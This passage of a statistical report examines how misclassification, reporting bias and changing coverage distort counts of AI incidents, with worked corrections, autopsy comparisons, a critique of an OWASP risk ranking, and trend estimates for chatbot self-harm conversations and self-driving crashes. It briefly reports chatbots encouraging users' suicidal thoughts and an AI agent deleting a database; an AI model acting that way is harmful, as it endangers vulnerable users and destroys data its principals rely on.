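| 60% and 95% | 85% and 95% | 20% | 25% |
| 60% and 95% | 60% and 90% | 20% | 30% |
| 60% and 95% | 85% and 90% | 20% | 20% |
| 60% and 95% | 85% and 85% | 20% | 14% |

If the error rates stayed the same, the true rise was 16 points, larger than the 9 points IBM reported, because respondents who miss 40 percent of AI attacks also miss much of the increase. If respondents became better at spotting AI attacks, raising sensitivity to 85 percent, but also blamed AI for more ordinary attacks, lowering specificity to 90 percent, the true share was 20 percent in both years. If specificity dropped to 85 percent instead, the true share fell from the first year to the second.

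The top row is the hardest to believe, because it holds only if a year of publicity about deepfakes and AI-written phishing had no effect on what respondents noticed or suspected. But that doesn't show which of the other rows is right, and IBM's two percentages fit every row equally well.

### Negative shares and other impossible answers

The formula fails when sensitivity and specificity add up to 100 percent. Suppose coders apply the label "malfunction" to 30 percent of true malfunctions and also to 30 percent of everything else. They will label 30 percent of all incidents as malfunctions whatever the true share is, so the true share can't be recovered from the recorded one, and the formula divides by zero.

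The correction becomes unreliable well before its denominator reaches zero. With a sensitivity of 40 percent and a specificity of 65 percent, the denominator is 0.05, so the formula multiplies both random error and any difference between recorded shares by 20. A recorded share of 36 percent then implies a true share of 20 percent, while a recorded share of 38 percent implies 60 percent. Even with the milder error rates assumed for IBM in 2025, the denominator is 0.55, so random error nearly doubles.

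The formula can also produce a share below zero or above 100 percent. If 3 percent of firms report an incident and the assumed specificity is 95 percent, false reports alone should be about 5 percent, and the corrected share is −3.6 percent. Either chance produced unusually few reports or the assumed specificity is too low. Some researchers replace negative shares with zero, as in *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity*, a paper on antibody tests, but a reader could mistake the zero for a finding that no incidents happened.

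Impossible answers help narrow down the error rates. If coders do better than chance, the recorded share must lie between 1 − specificity and the sensitivity (ignoring random variation). IBM's recorded share was 16 percent in 2025, so its specificity must have been at least 84 percent. Edwards and colleagues advise excluding combinations of sensitivity and specificity that are incompatible with the recorded share.

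### Correcting several causes at once

With more than two causes, the analyst needs the whole misclassification matrix. The best-developed example comes from verbal autopsy, a method used in countries where most people die without a doctor present. Interviewers ask relatives about the illness, and a program assigns a cause of death from their answers, much as a classifier labels an AI incident from a journalist's account.

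Fiksel, Gilbert and colleagues (2023), in *Correcting for Verbal Autopsy Misclassification Bias in Cause-Specific Mortality Estimates*, explain the correction with two hypothetical causes of death. A program correctly classifies 95 percent of deaths from cause A and 65 percent of deaths from cause B, and assigns the other 35 percent of B's deaths to A. If it assigns 53 percent of all deaths to A, the true shares are 30 percent for A and 70 percent for B, so B is the more common cause even though the program assigned more deaths to A.

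The same reasoning recovers the trend in the earlier example with malfunction, misuse and poor oversight, where coders recorded more malfunctions although the true number had fallen. In the second year they recorded 398 malfunctions, 359 cases of misuse and 243 of poor oversight. Each total is a sum of contributions from the three true causes:

398 = 0.85 × malfunctions + 0.05 × misuse + 0.40 × poor oversight

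359 = 0.05 × malfunctions + 0.90 × misuse + 0.10 × poor oversight

243 = 0.10 × malfunctions + 0.05 × misuse + 0.50 × poor oversight

The three equations in three unknowns have one solution, 260 malfunctions, 340 cases of misuse and 400 of poor oversight, which are the true numbers. In matrix form, the equations are q = Mᵀp, where q lists the recorded totals, p lists the true ones, and M is the misclassification matrix, with a row for each true cause. Inverting Mᵀ gives the solution, p = (Mᵀ)⁻¹q.

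A small error in the matrix can greatly change the corrected counts. Suppose the analyst believes that coders record 45 percent of oversight failures as malfunctions and 45 percent correctly, when the real figures are 40 and 50 percent. From the same totals, the analyst would then estimate 207 malfunctions instead of 260. Fiksel and colleagues warn that solving the equations directly can give "unstable and absurd estimates", including shares below 0 or above 100 percent.

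The worst case is a label that coders apply about equally often whatever the true cause, because its total then gives almost no information about how common any cause is. *VA-Calibration* (Pramanik, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes software that by default doesn't correct a label if its rate varies by less than 10 percentage points across the true causes. The software's Bayesian model, which combines the data with prior assumptions, keeps every share between 0 and 100 percent and pulls the result towards the uncorrected shares when the data are weak.

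Estimating the error rates for a long list of causes takes far more checked cases than anyone is likely to have. For Fiksel and colleagues, 30 causes would have needed a matrix of 900 rates, and they had only 426 children's deaths and 614 newborns' deaths with a well-established cause, so they grouped the causes into seven for children and five for newborns. Pramanik and colleagues instead reduce the number of rates by assuming that whenever the program fails to recognise a cause, it falls back on the same few answers, whatever the true cause. For the 24 risk subdomains in MIT's taxonomy, this would cut the number of unknown rates from 552 to 47. The assumption is only approximate, so their full model departs from it where there are enough data.

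Fiksel and colleagues had two programs assign causes to 1,589 children's deaths in Mozambique. On average, the programs attributed 14 percent to malaria, and the correction raised that share to 27 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 19 to 33. One program had recognised only 44 percent of malaria deaths and attributed another 23 percent of them to pneumonia. Among newborns, the correction lowered the share of deaths due to premature birth from 23 percent to 8.

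These corrections depend on error rates measured elsewhere. The checked deaths came from hospitals in seven countries, while most of the deaths in the Mozambican data happened outside hospital. Pramanik and colleagues argue that borrowing the rates is reasonable because a disease tends to produce similar symptoms everywhere. But *Modeling Structure and Country-specific Heterogeneity in Misclassification Matrices* (2023) found that the rates differed substantially between countries and that ignoring this biased the correction. Borrowed rates would probably work less well for AI incidents. Malaria causes much the same fever every year, but a typical AI malfunction of 2021, such as a mistranslated post, has little in common with an agent deleting a database in 2025.

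### Probabilistic bias analysis

When nobody has measured the error rates, an analyst can still estimate how much they affect the counts by trying many values. In a probabilistic bias analysis, she chooses a range of plausible values for each rate and decides how likely each one is. A computer draws one value for each rate at random, corrects the counts, and repeats this thousands of times, discarding combinations that give impossible results. The spread of the remaining results shows how uncertain the corrected counts are. A full analysis also adds random sampling error to each draw.

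Suppose an analyst thinks that IBM's respondents had a sensitivity between 50 and 90 percent and a specificity between 85 and 99 percent. The true share for 2026 could then be anywhere from 13 to 49 percent, though most draws would land well inside those limits. If she could narrow the ranges to 68–72 percent and 94–96 percent, the true share would lie between 29 and 33 percent. Surveying ten times as many organisations would not narrow it in the same way, because a larger sample reduces only the sampling error, not the uncertainty about sensitivity and specificity.

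The crucial choice in estimating a trend is whether to draw sensitivity and specificity once for both years or separately for each. With the wide ranges, the true share for 2025 is between 1 and 31 percent. If the analyst draws the rates once, the share always rises, by 10 to 26 percentage points. With separate draws, the change ranges from a fall of 17 points to a rise of 48. Drawing once assumes that respondents' ability to recognise AI did not change, which is disputed. Applying separate draws assumes that accuracy in one year is unrelated to accuracy in the next. A sensible analyst would let the rates differ somewhat between the years and report how the estimated change depends on the size of that difference.

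The ranges should also reflect how hard the cases are. *From Alarms to Probabilities* applies the Rogan-Gladen formula to people's reviews of fault alarms from industrial machines. It assumes that reviewers wrongly confirm 5 to 10 percent of false alarms in groups of clear cases. It raises the range to 15 to 30 percent for a group with many borderline cases, partly because reviewers wrongly confirmed 57.9 percent of false alarms in a blind test of the hardest cases. If a repository took in more ambiguous incidents each year, an analyst would need to assume a lower specificity each year.

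### What could serve as the true cause

Measured error rates would be better than assumed ones, but measuring them requires incidents whose true cause somebody has established. The main candidates for that reference standard are logs, independent investigations and court findings:

| Evidence | What it can establish | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | What inputs a system received and what it did | The company may have deleted them, and they often don't explain why the system acted as it did |
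| Independent investigation | A chain of causes, including people's decisions | Investigators take on few cases, mostly severe ones, and may need the company's cooperation |
| Court finding | Facts that the judge had to decide | It may come years later, a settlement produces none, and a judge can stop once responsibility is clear |

Court findings do not always show whether a recorded cause is right. For example, a researcher could not use the judgment in *State v. Smith* to check a database's "generative AI" label.

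Even complete logs can leave out part of the cause. Sidhu and colleagues argue that investigators need organisational records as well as system records, including who approved a change and which safeguards were supposed to be in place. If a manager gave an agent access to live data despite a written warning, the agent's commands would show only what it did with that access. Sidhu and colleagues add that current designs for agents' memory may not let investigators trace an incident through several agents working together.

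A panel that combines all the available evidence would probably identify causes more accurately than any single source. Fiksel and colleagues used checked deaths from a project in which doctors, pathologists and microbiologists together reviewed each child's tissue samples, laboratory tests and medical records. Even so, the causes these panels assigned agreed with those from full autopsies only about 75 percent of the time.

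The panel's choice of incidents also matters. If it checks only incidents recorded as malfunctions, it can't calculate the sensitivity, because it never sees the malfunctions recorded under other causes. If it chooses the most puzzling incidents, it will overestimate the coders' errors. A random sample from every recorded cause avoids both problems, but it has to be large. To measure a sensitivity of about 60 percent to within 10 points either way, the panel would need about 92 true malfunctions. If 30 percent of incidents are malfunctions, the panel would have to investigate roughly 300 incidents, and repeat the work whenever the classifier or the mix of incidents changes.

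### Death certificates checked by autopsy

Medicine offers a precedent, because pathologists have compared the cause of death on many death certificates with the findings of an autopsy. Mieno, Tanaka and colleagues (2016), in *Accuracy of Death Certificates and Assessment of Factors for Misclassification*, studied 450 autopsies at a hospital for elderly people in Tokyo. Two pathologists determined the underlying cause from the autopsy and the clinical records together:

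| Cause | On certificates | By autopsy and records | In both | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 156 | 182 | 146 | 80% | 96% |
| Heart disease | 53 | 67 | 40 | 60% | 97% |
| Pneumonia | 57 | 22 | 10 | 45% | 89% |

Doctors recorded pneumonia more than twice as often as the pathologists found it, and only 10 of the 57 certificates that named it were right. These doctors had examined the patients while they were alive, but most people who write about AI incidents have not examined the systems involved.

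The Rogan-Gladen formula converts the 57 certificates to exactly 22 deaths from pneumonia. This only confirms the algebra, since the error rates came from the same 450 people. The 95 percent confidence interval for the specificity runs from 85.7 to 91.8 percent. The formula gives −24 deaths at the lower end and 54 at the upper end. So even with 450 autopsies, the researchers could not have corrected another hospital's pneumonia total with much confidence.

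A US research programme performs autopsies on former nuclear workers who volunteered, so nobody selects the deaths for being suspicious or puzzling. *Misclassification of causes of death among a small all-autopsied group* (McComish, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that certificates and autopsies agreed on the broad category of disease in 74.6 percent of 268 deaths. The cancer totals were almost the same, 80 on certificates and 83 by autopsy, although the certificates wrongly attributed 8 deaths to cancer and missed 11 cancer deaths.

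The two studies make it possible to try out borrowed error rates on real data. Respiratory disease accounted for 9.7 percent of the nuclear workers' certificates. With the Tokyo hospital's sensitivity of 71 percent and specificity of 87 percent for respiratory disease, the corrected share is about −6 percent, while the autopsies put it at 7 percent. For cancer, the Tokyo rates give a believable 34 percent. The certificates had said 30 percent and the autopsies 31, so the correction made the estimate worse, with nothing to warn the analyst. (The cancer categories also differ slightly between the studies.)

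McComish and colleagues also found that a record can look more accurate because its writer has seen the reference standard. Agreement was 86.8 percent when the doctor had used the autopsy findings to complete the certificate, and 64.0 percent when the doctor hadn't. Repository entries would look more accurate for the same reason if editors updated them from investigation reports before researchers compared the two. To measure the accuracy of early accounts, researchers would need to save each entry as it stood before the investigation ended.

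Only about a quarter of autopsy reports contained a section that named the cause of death, and a doctor sometimes had to work it out from a list of diagnoses. Pathologists also don't examine a random sample of deaths. In *Cause of death and the autopsy rate in an elderly population*, a study of 59,760 deaths, they had autopsied 6.3 percent overall, but 14.3 percent of deaths from infectious diseases and 5.5 percent of deaths from cancer.

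News-based repositories are more like relatives' accounts of a death than doctors' certificates. *Validation of physician certified verbal autopsy using conventional autopsy* checked the causes that Brazilian doctors assigned from interviews against autopsy findings. The median sensitivity across causes was 39.4 percent, and for pneumonia it was 8.3 percent. The Brazilian and Tokyo figures are hard to compare because the patients and lists of causes differ, but they make it plausible that, for some causes, labels based on second-hand accounts of AI incidents could be wrong about as often as they are right.

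### Pairs of reports under the EU rules

Companies in the European Union may soon produce the early and late accounts that researchers need. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, sets out a series of reports on each serious incident. The initial report is due within 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harms. It has to describe the chain of events and the model's involvement, so it will usually contain a likely cause. Companies then update it at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. The final report is due within 60 days of resolution and has to include a root cause analysis covering the model's inputs, outputs and any failed safeguards.

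The EU's AI Office, which receives these reports, could code the likely cause in each initial report and the root cause in the final one. If 100 final reports gave malfunction as the root cause and 70 of the matching initial reports gave it as the likely cause, initial reports would have a sensitivity of 70 percent for malfunctions. The office could check a public repository by comparing the repository's labels for the same incidents with the final reports. It could release only the misclassification matrix without publishing the reports. Pramanik and colleagues' software uses published matrices in this way, without access to records of the individual deaths.

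The reports would be an imperfect reference standard. The same company writes the early and the late account, so if it wrongly blames a customer in both, comparing them won't reveal the error. A company may also report several similar incidents together, which makes them harder to match with repository entries. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* suggests that the Commission's template lacks a clear field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. Anyone pairing early and late reports would need that field, and the Commission could easily add it.

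The number of incidents will also be a problem. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be covered, and those companies may not have 300 serious incidents a year between them. More reports could come from a separate reporting duty on providers of high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) announced draft guidance and a reporting template for that duty, which the Commission then expected to apply from August 2026. But according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery that already have their own safety laws. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the same reform puts the AI Office in charge of systems that companies build on their own general-purpose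 models, and that the office will receive some serious incident reports directly. This should at least put more of the reports in one place.

### The OWASP study's corrected ranking

Lambros and Wilson tried to correct AI incident counts for misclassification in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*. Both are members of a working group at OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of the most important software security risks. The group ranks the risks of language-model applications mainly by expert vote, and the paper compares that vote with recorded incidents.

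The researchers collected 7,714 incidents and used the votes of three language models to label 6,639 of them, each with one of 20 risk categories. Public databases of software vulnerabilities supplied 6,297 of the labelled incidents, and the AIAAIC Repository supplied the other 342, mostly news accounts of harm. One reviewer then judged 1,200 incidents by hand. He chose a label from the text alone, looked at the models' votes, and then chose a final label.

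The predictive value of the labels, meaning the share of incidents with a given label that belonged there, varied widely. It was 93 percent for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads, but only 13 percent for weaknesses in vector databases, which applications use to look up related text.

Lambros and Wilson put these error rates into a Bayesian model that treats each recorded count as a noisy measurement of the true rate. The model allows counts to vary more than chance alone would produce, and 16,000 random draws give a range of plausible ranks for each risk. The corrected ranking agreed only weakly with that of about 29 experts. The weighted kappa was 0.20, with a 90 percent interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the data are compatible with no agreement beyond chance. Experts ranked prompt injection first and misinformation thirteenth. In the corrected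 ranking, misinformation was second and prompt injection was twelfth, with an interval from fourth to eighteenth.

Weak agreement between the two rankings doesn't show that the correction failed. The experts were rating importance, not frequency, and they could reasonably put an attack first because it would be common if companies stopped defending against it. The previous year's list may also have influenced them. Neither ranking can serve as a standard for judging the other.

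One weakness of the correction is that all 323 checks made specifically on predictive value came from the vulnerability databases. The model therefore treats any predictive value from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely for the AIAAIC incidents. If 100 of those incidents had a given label, anywhere from about 3 to 97 of them could be correct under this assumption.

For 16 of the 20 categories, the model also used an assumed sensitivity of about 1 percent for the AIAAIC incidents, because there was no direct measurement. A low sensitivity pushes the corrected count up, although Lambros and Wilson call the assumption "conservative". At 1 percent, each correctly labelled incident represents 100 real ones. The assumed distribution puts the sensitivity mostly between 0.03 and 3.6 percent, so one incident could represent about 28 to 4,000. Misinformation's high rank relies heavily on the AIAAIC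 incidents, and Lambros and Wilson say better measurement is most likely to move it.

Another weakness is the handling of incidents that belong in none of the 20 categories, such as a biased hiring tool. These made up about 38 percent of the adjudicated set. According to the study's discussion of its limits, the classifier behind the ranking never uses the label "out of scope" and assigns all such incidents to one of the categories. This is hard to reconcile with an earlier passage, in which the models' consensus leaves 2,394 incidents out of scope. If the classifier never uses the label, its sensitivity for that label is zero, so the misclassification matrix contains a column of zeros and can't be inverted.

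Predictive values can partly avoid this problem. *Validation Study Methods for Estimating Odds Ratio* found in simulations that using predictive values directly was more precise than correcting with sensitivity and specificity. If 60 of the 100 incidents in a category belong there, an analyst can subtract the other 40 from the count without knowing where they should have gone. But the predictive value has to come from the same mix of incidents, because it falls when the mix includes more out-of-scope incidents. The method is therefore reasonable for the vulnerability databases, where the reviewer measured predictive value, but unreliable for the AIAAIC incidents, where he mostly didn't.

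The study also gets the direction of one correction wrong. It states that categories with low predictive value "get large upward corrections" because much of their count is noise. Correctly labelled incidents equal the recorded count times the predictive value, and they also equal the true count times the sensitivity, so:

true count = recorded count × predictive value ÷ sensitivity

A low predictive value therefore lowers the count. If 100 incidents are labelled as vector-database weaknesses and 13 percent of the labels are right, only 13 are real. The corrected count could exceed 100 only if the classifier had also missed more than 87 percent of the true cases. The mistake may be only in the explanation, since the study correctly describes a downward correction for categories with a predictive value above 50 percent. The code is public, so someone could check which way the model moves the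 counts. The mistake does not affect the final position of vector-database weaknesses, which Lambros and Wilson took from the expert vote alone.

The 1,200 adjudicated labels are a weaker reference standard than their number suggests. One of the project's own authors assigned them all. His initial labels disagreed with the models' consensus in about 75 percent of cases, or roughly 900, but his final labels overruled it in only 553. He must therefore have switched to the models' answer around 350 times after seeing it. He may have been right to switch, but the labels are no longer independent of the classifier they are supposed to test.

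Lambros and Wilson argue that the ranking is robust because four "frontier" language models did no better than the original classifier. They tested models released in 2024 and 2025, and three of them appear to be the same ones that voted on the original labels, so the test shows little about how well a current model would do. Anyone can repeat the test with a newer model, because they published the reviewer's blind and final labels. Replacing the assumptions about the AIAAIC incidents would take even less work, since there are only 342 and a small team could read them all.

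## What the records can show about which AI risks are growing

Most public claims that an AI risk is growing are based on raw counts from different periods. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual report on the field, counted 149 AI incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a paper on evaluating advanced AI, cites these totals under the heading "The Acceleration of Documented Harm", but the growth rate was almost the same in both years (56 percent, then 55). A larger problem is that the totals cover only recorded incidents, which can increase for reasons unrelated to harm.

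### What goes into a recorded count

Four quantities determine how many incidents a repository records:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × chance of being recorded + incidents wrongly included

Total harm, the number of incidents that really happened, is exposure multiplied by harm per unit of exposure. The chance that an incident is recorded combines the effects of all six filters between a harm and a database entry.

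Suppose a repository records 100 incidents involving a chatbot in one year and 200 in the next. Any of these invented explanations would produce that rise:

| | Uses | Harms per million uses | Total harms | Chance of being recorded | Wrongly included | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10 million | 100 | 1,000 | 8% | 20 | 100 |
| Second year, if people used it more | 22.5 million | 100 | 2,250 | 8% | 20 | 200 |
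| Second year, if it became more dangerous | 10 million | 225 | 2,250 | 8% | 20 | 200 |
| Second year, if journalists paid more attention | 10 million | 100 | 1,000 | 18% | 20 | 200 |
| Second year, if editors let in more wrong entries | 10 million | 100 | 1,000 | 8% | 120 | 200 |
| Second year, if several things changed | 20 million | 40 | 800 | 22.5% | 20 | 200 |

In the bottom row, the chatbot harmed fewer people in total and became 60 percent safer per use, but the recorded count still doubled. The counts of 100 and 200 fit all five explanations, so we can't work out any of the four quantities from them. The developer should look for what changed in the chatbot if it has become more dangerous, but there is no such change to find if journalists have just become more attentive.

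"Growing risk" can mean more total harm or more harm per use, and one can rise while the other falls. A charity planning help for victims needs to know the total harm, while someone deciding whether to use a product needs to know the harm per use.

Some researchers word their findings to allow for this. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examines 1,331 incidents involving children, drawn from the AIID, the AIM and AIAAIC. It finds that incidents rose sharply from about 2020 and faster still after 2022. It describes the increase in malicious use as consistent with the "growing visibility" of incidents such as deepfake sexual abuse material, which leaves open how much the abuse itself increased.

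Dividing by the volume of news doesn't solve the problem. In December 2026 the front page of the OECD's *AIM* listed about 19,660 incidents and hazards, and reported that incidents had fallen as a share of all AI news. A burst of product launches would lower that share by adding to the total, without preventing any harm. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's entries into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage. Privacy's share can fall even when stories about privacy rise by half, if stories about deepfakes double.

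### The argument that stable biases cancel

Mengesha and colleagues argue that flawed counts can still reveal a trend. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. A repository records only a fraction of all harms, and nobody knows how large that fraction is.
2. The fraction was the same in both years.
3. Wrongly included incidents are too few to matter.
4. The definition of an incident and the method of classifying it did not change.
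5. So the unknown fraction cancels when an analyst divides one year's count by the other's, and the result is the growth in total harm.
6. Dividing that by the growth in exposure gives the change in harm per use.

If a repository catches a stable share of harms, a rise from 40 recorded incidents to 60 means that total harm rose by half, whether that share is 1 percent or 50 percent. This logic is sound, and it would make a great deal of bad data useful if reporting were stable. Mengesha and colleagues concede that stable reporting "often does not hold in practice", because of viral stories, new reporting rules and expanding databases. They add that the method can't help with harms the database never captures, and that it is less reliable when counts are small.

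### Did the chance of being recorded stay the same?

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, identifies two opposite effects on the number of incidents the AIID records. People submit more incidents when public attention to AI rises, but journalists may stop covering individual failures as AI becomes routine. These effects are unlikely to cancel out every year.

Self-driving cars are a rare case in which AI incident records can be checked against mandatory reports. California requires companies that test these cars on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with vehicle incidents in the AIID from January 2019 to February 2025. One co-author, McGregor, wrote the paper that introduced the AIID.

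The AIID recorded between zero and four incidents a month, while companies reported as many as 22 collisions a month. The correlation between the two series was only 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Shifting one series by up to six months to allow for late reporting raised the correlation to at most 0.199. The researchers also used a program to sort each month into one of six phases of risk, first from the AIID and then from the collision reports. The two sets of phases agreed barely more than chance would predict, with a kappa of 0.062.

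The correlation is low partly because the monthly counts are small. Suppose collisions average 10 a month with a standard deviation of 5, and the AIID records a constant 8 percent of them. Chance alone would then limit the correlation to about 0.4. The AIID series also seems to include Teslas driven under human supervision, which California's collision reports for autonomous vehicles would leave out. But the observed correlation of 0.123 is well below 0.4, which is hard to reconcile with a constant chance of being recorded, even for a kind of incident that journalists follow closely.

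The share of incidents that gets recorded can change when the mix of severe and minor incidents changes, even if people report and record them as before. Suppose a repository always records 50 percent of severe incidents and 5 percent of minor ones. In a year with 100 severe and 1,000 minor incidents, it records 100. If there are 200 severe and 800 minor incidents the next year, it records 140. The count rises by 40 percent while the number of incidents falls from 1,100 to 1,000. To avoid this distortion, an analyst has to compare severe and minor incidents separately from year to year.

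### Wrong entries, new classifiers and late reports

A constant number of wrong entries makes growth look smaller than it is. If a database gains 50 wrong entries each year while genuine entries rise from 50 to 100, the recorded count rises by only half although the genuine count has doubled. Wrong entries that increase with the volume of AI news make growth look larger than it is. Duplicates and general articles, for example, accounted for nearly all of the roughly tenfold rise that Mengesha and colleagues first found in the AIM's entries on chatbots and self-harm.

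The OECD monitor's newest entries in early December 2026 included a speech by the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, and Samsung's plan to unveil a humanoid robot. The program labels these as hazards, so they count toward the headline total of 19,660 but not toward the number of incidents. It also filed one fall in the price of bitcoin as two hazards. In Taiwan, bank staff and police stopped an 81-year-old man from sending money to a romance scammer. The program labeled this an incident, even though it described the harm as "narrowly averted".

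Keeping definitions and classifiers the same across years is easier, because an analyst can relabel both years with the same program. Mengesha and colleagues did this for the AIID, and they log the exact model used in each run. Comparing 2024 with 2025 in the AIM is less reliable until the OECD finishes relabelling its entries from before November 2024.

Incidents that are reported late can be missing from the most recent year's count. Mengesha and colleagues' program waits three months after a period ends before counting it. That is more than enough for deepfakes, where Abraham and colleagues found a median reporting delay of one day since 2021. For vehicle incidents, the average delay was 170 days, and their fitted curve implies that about a quarter take more than 90 days to appear. A real rise in vehicle incidents in the latest year would therefore look smaller than it was.

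### How much recording would have to change

When an analyst can't show that recording was stable, she can calculate how unstable it would have to be to explain a rise away. Ignoring wrong entries:

growth in total harm = growth in recorded incidents ÷ growth in the chance of being recorded

The AI Index's incident count rose 2.4-fold, from 149 in 2023 to 362 in 2025. If total harm stayed the same, an incident's chance of being recorded must have risen 2.4-fold, for example from 5 to 12 percent. A change of that size is quite possible, since reports of side effects from a New Zealand thyroid drug rose about 2,000-fold during a health scare. Total harm is unlikely to have stayed flat while so many people took up generative AI, but that is a judgement about exposure, which the incident counts do not measure.

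An even smaller change in recording could explain an apparent rise in harm per use. If the use of AI doubled over those two years, incidents would need to have become only 1.2 times as likely to be recorded. If use tripled, harm per use would have fallen even if the chance of being recorded stayed the same.

Since nobody can record more than 100 percent of incidents, there is also a limit to how much recording can improve:

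growth in total harm ≥ growth in recorded incidents × first-year chance of being recorded

If a repository caught 60 percent of incidents in the first year, recording could have improved at most 1.67-fold, so harm must have risen at least 1.46-fold (2.43 × 0.6). If it caught only 5 percent, total harm could have fallen by as much as 88 percent. The size of the recorded fraction therefore matters unless we can assume, as the stable-bias argument does, that the fraction stayed constant.

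### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues turn their reasoning into a procedure. An analyst first writes a precise question that specifies who or what is at risk, what creates the opportunity for harm, which event to count and over what period. She then estimates harm and exposure in two periods from direct measurements, a combination of partial sources or expert judgement. If the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, she gives no answer. The two trends together determine a label:

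| | Harm per use falling | Harm per use rising |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rising | Mitigating | Escalating |
| Exposure falling | Receding | Concentrating |

Their main example concerns US users who turn to a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. It counts the conversations in which the chatbot encourages those thoughts or fails to discourage them. A search of the AIID found two matching incidents in 2024, with one harm each, and 12 in 2025, with between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. The jump presumably comes from entries that describe many cases at once, since three of the 12 were composite accounts, including one based on an OpenAI statement about its users. As a trend, this would be a rise of at least 5,000-fold. Mengesha and colleagues sensibly use it only as a lower bound, and base their main estimate on other sources:

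| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

(The paper prints the last figure as 0.55.) The label is "mitigating" because harm per conversation fell by nearly half, even though total harm rose by two thirds.

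Each estimate has an uncertainty factor. A factor of 2 means the true value has a 95 percent chance of lying between half and twice the estimate. A program draws values at random many times and classifies each draw as mitigating, escalating or unclassifiable. A draw is unclassifiable if either trend is within about 5 percent of flat. The program then shifts more weight to "unclassifiable" if the draws disagree about a trend's direction. The final weights were 58.6 percent mitigating, 31.6 percent unclassifiable and 9.8 percent escalating.

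These weights depend on factors that the analyst chooses and on the program's assumption that errors in harm and exposure are independent. Here they aren't, because both depend on the number of conversations about suicide or self-harm. Mengesha and colleagues held the rate at which people raise these subjects fixed at 0.15 percent, so the number of such conversations grew only because use did. That number cancels out of harm per conversation, so the fall from 60 to 33 percent depends almost entirely on OpenAI's own figures for how often its models gave undesired replies, which Mengesha and colleagues extended to other companies.

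Extending the figures from OpenAI to other companies matters less than one might expect. If the figures are right for OpenAI, but other companies had 30 percent of the conversations and their chatbots did not improve, the harmful share in 2025 would be 41 percent, still well below 60. For the share to stay at 60 percent, other companies would need at least 40 percent of the conversations, and at exactly 40 percent, all of theirs would have to be harmful.

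But if OpenAI measured its own replies wrongly, nothing else in the calculation would reveal the error. The company has the best data and an interest in showing improvement. An earlier draft of the paper, which used surveys instead of company data to estimate exposure, labelled the same question "escalating".

Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that total harm can grow under a "mitigating" label. With three times as many conversations, the harmful share would have had to fall to 20 percent to keep the number of harmful conversations at 2.4 million.

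### Six other risks

The evidence for other risks varies widely:

| Risk | Total harm | Harm per use | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car crashes | Rose | Fell | Mileage is partly an estimate |
| AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms | Not known | Not known | Nobody counts attempts or can see attackers' use of AI |
| Deepfake investment scams | Probably rose | Not known | Few victims complain, and nobody counts attempts |
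| Voice-clone fraud | Rose from almost nothing; recent growth uncertain | Not known | No measure of how many cloned calls people receive |
| Wrongful arrests after facial recognition | Not known | Not known | Very few recorded cases |
| Misbehaviour by AI agents | Probably rose; attention certainly did | Not known | Companies began searching harder |

**Self-driving cars.** US rules require companies to report certain crashes if the automated system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. Mengesha and colleagues count 537 such reports involving injury or property damage in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They estimate that the cars drove 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so the rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 reports per million miles. They give 91 percent weight to "mitigating", 6.9 percent to "unclassifiable" and 2.1 percent to "escalating".

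The mileage for 2025 is the weakest part of the calculation. It comes from scaling up the mileage of Waymo, the largest operator, using the average of two estimates of its market share, 49 and 68 percent. The 68 percent is Waymo's share of crash reports, so using it as a share of miles assumes that Waymo crashes as often per mile as its competitors. But the direction of the trend doesn't depend on the mileage estimate. Even if every other company had stopped driving after May 2025, the same figures would give about 131 million miles for the year and a rate of 7.8, still below the 9.4 of 2024.

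Several companies can report the same crash, and early reports may be incomplete. Most reports concern property damage, so a falling rate can't show that deaths or serious injuries became rarer per mile. The count also includes crashes that another driver caused and leaves out any crashes avoided because a self-driving car replaced a human driver. In Abraham and colleagues' California data, incidents per million miles also declined, but chance could easily produce a decline of that size (p = 0.27).

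**Cyberattacks.** The AIID and the AIM together contain fewer than ten matching incidents at large financial firms for either year, so Mengesha and colleagues turned to Verizon's data. Confirmed breaches at financial and insurance organisations of all sizes rose from 927 to 1,300, while those at organisations known to have at least 1,000 employees fell from 117 to 50. Verizon didn't know the organisation's size in 892 of the 1,300 cases, so the number of breaches at large organisations could be anywhere from 50 to 942, and the researchers rightly called the trend unclassifiable.

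They also assumed that nearly all sophisticated attackers now use AI. On that assumption, a count of AI-enabled attacks is little more than a count of attacks. *The Watchtower Imperative* cites the security firm CrowdStrike's finding that attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" rose 89 percent in a year. If a gang that attacks 100 companies every year starts translating its emails with a chatbot, such a count could rise by 100 without any additional attacks.

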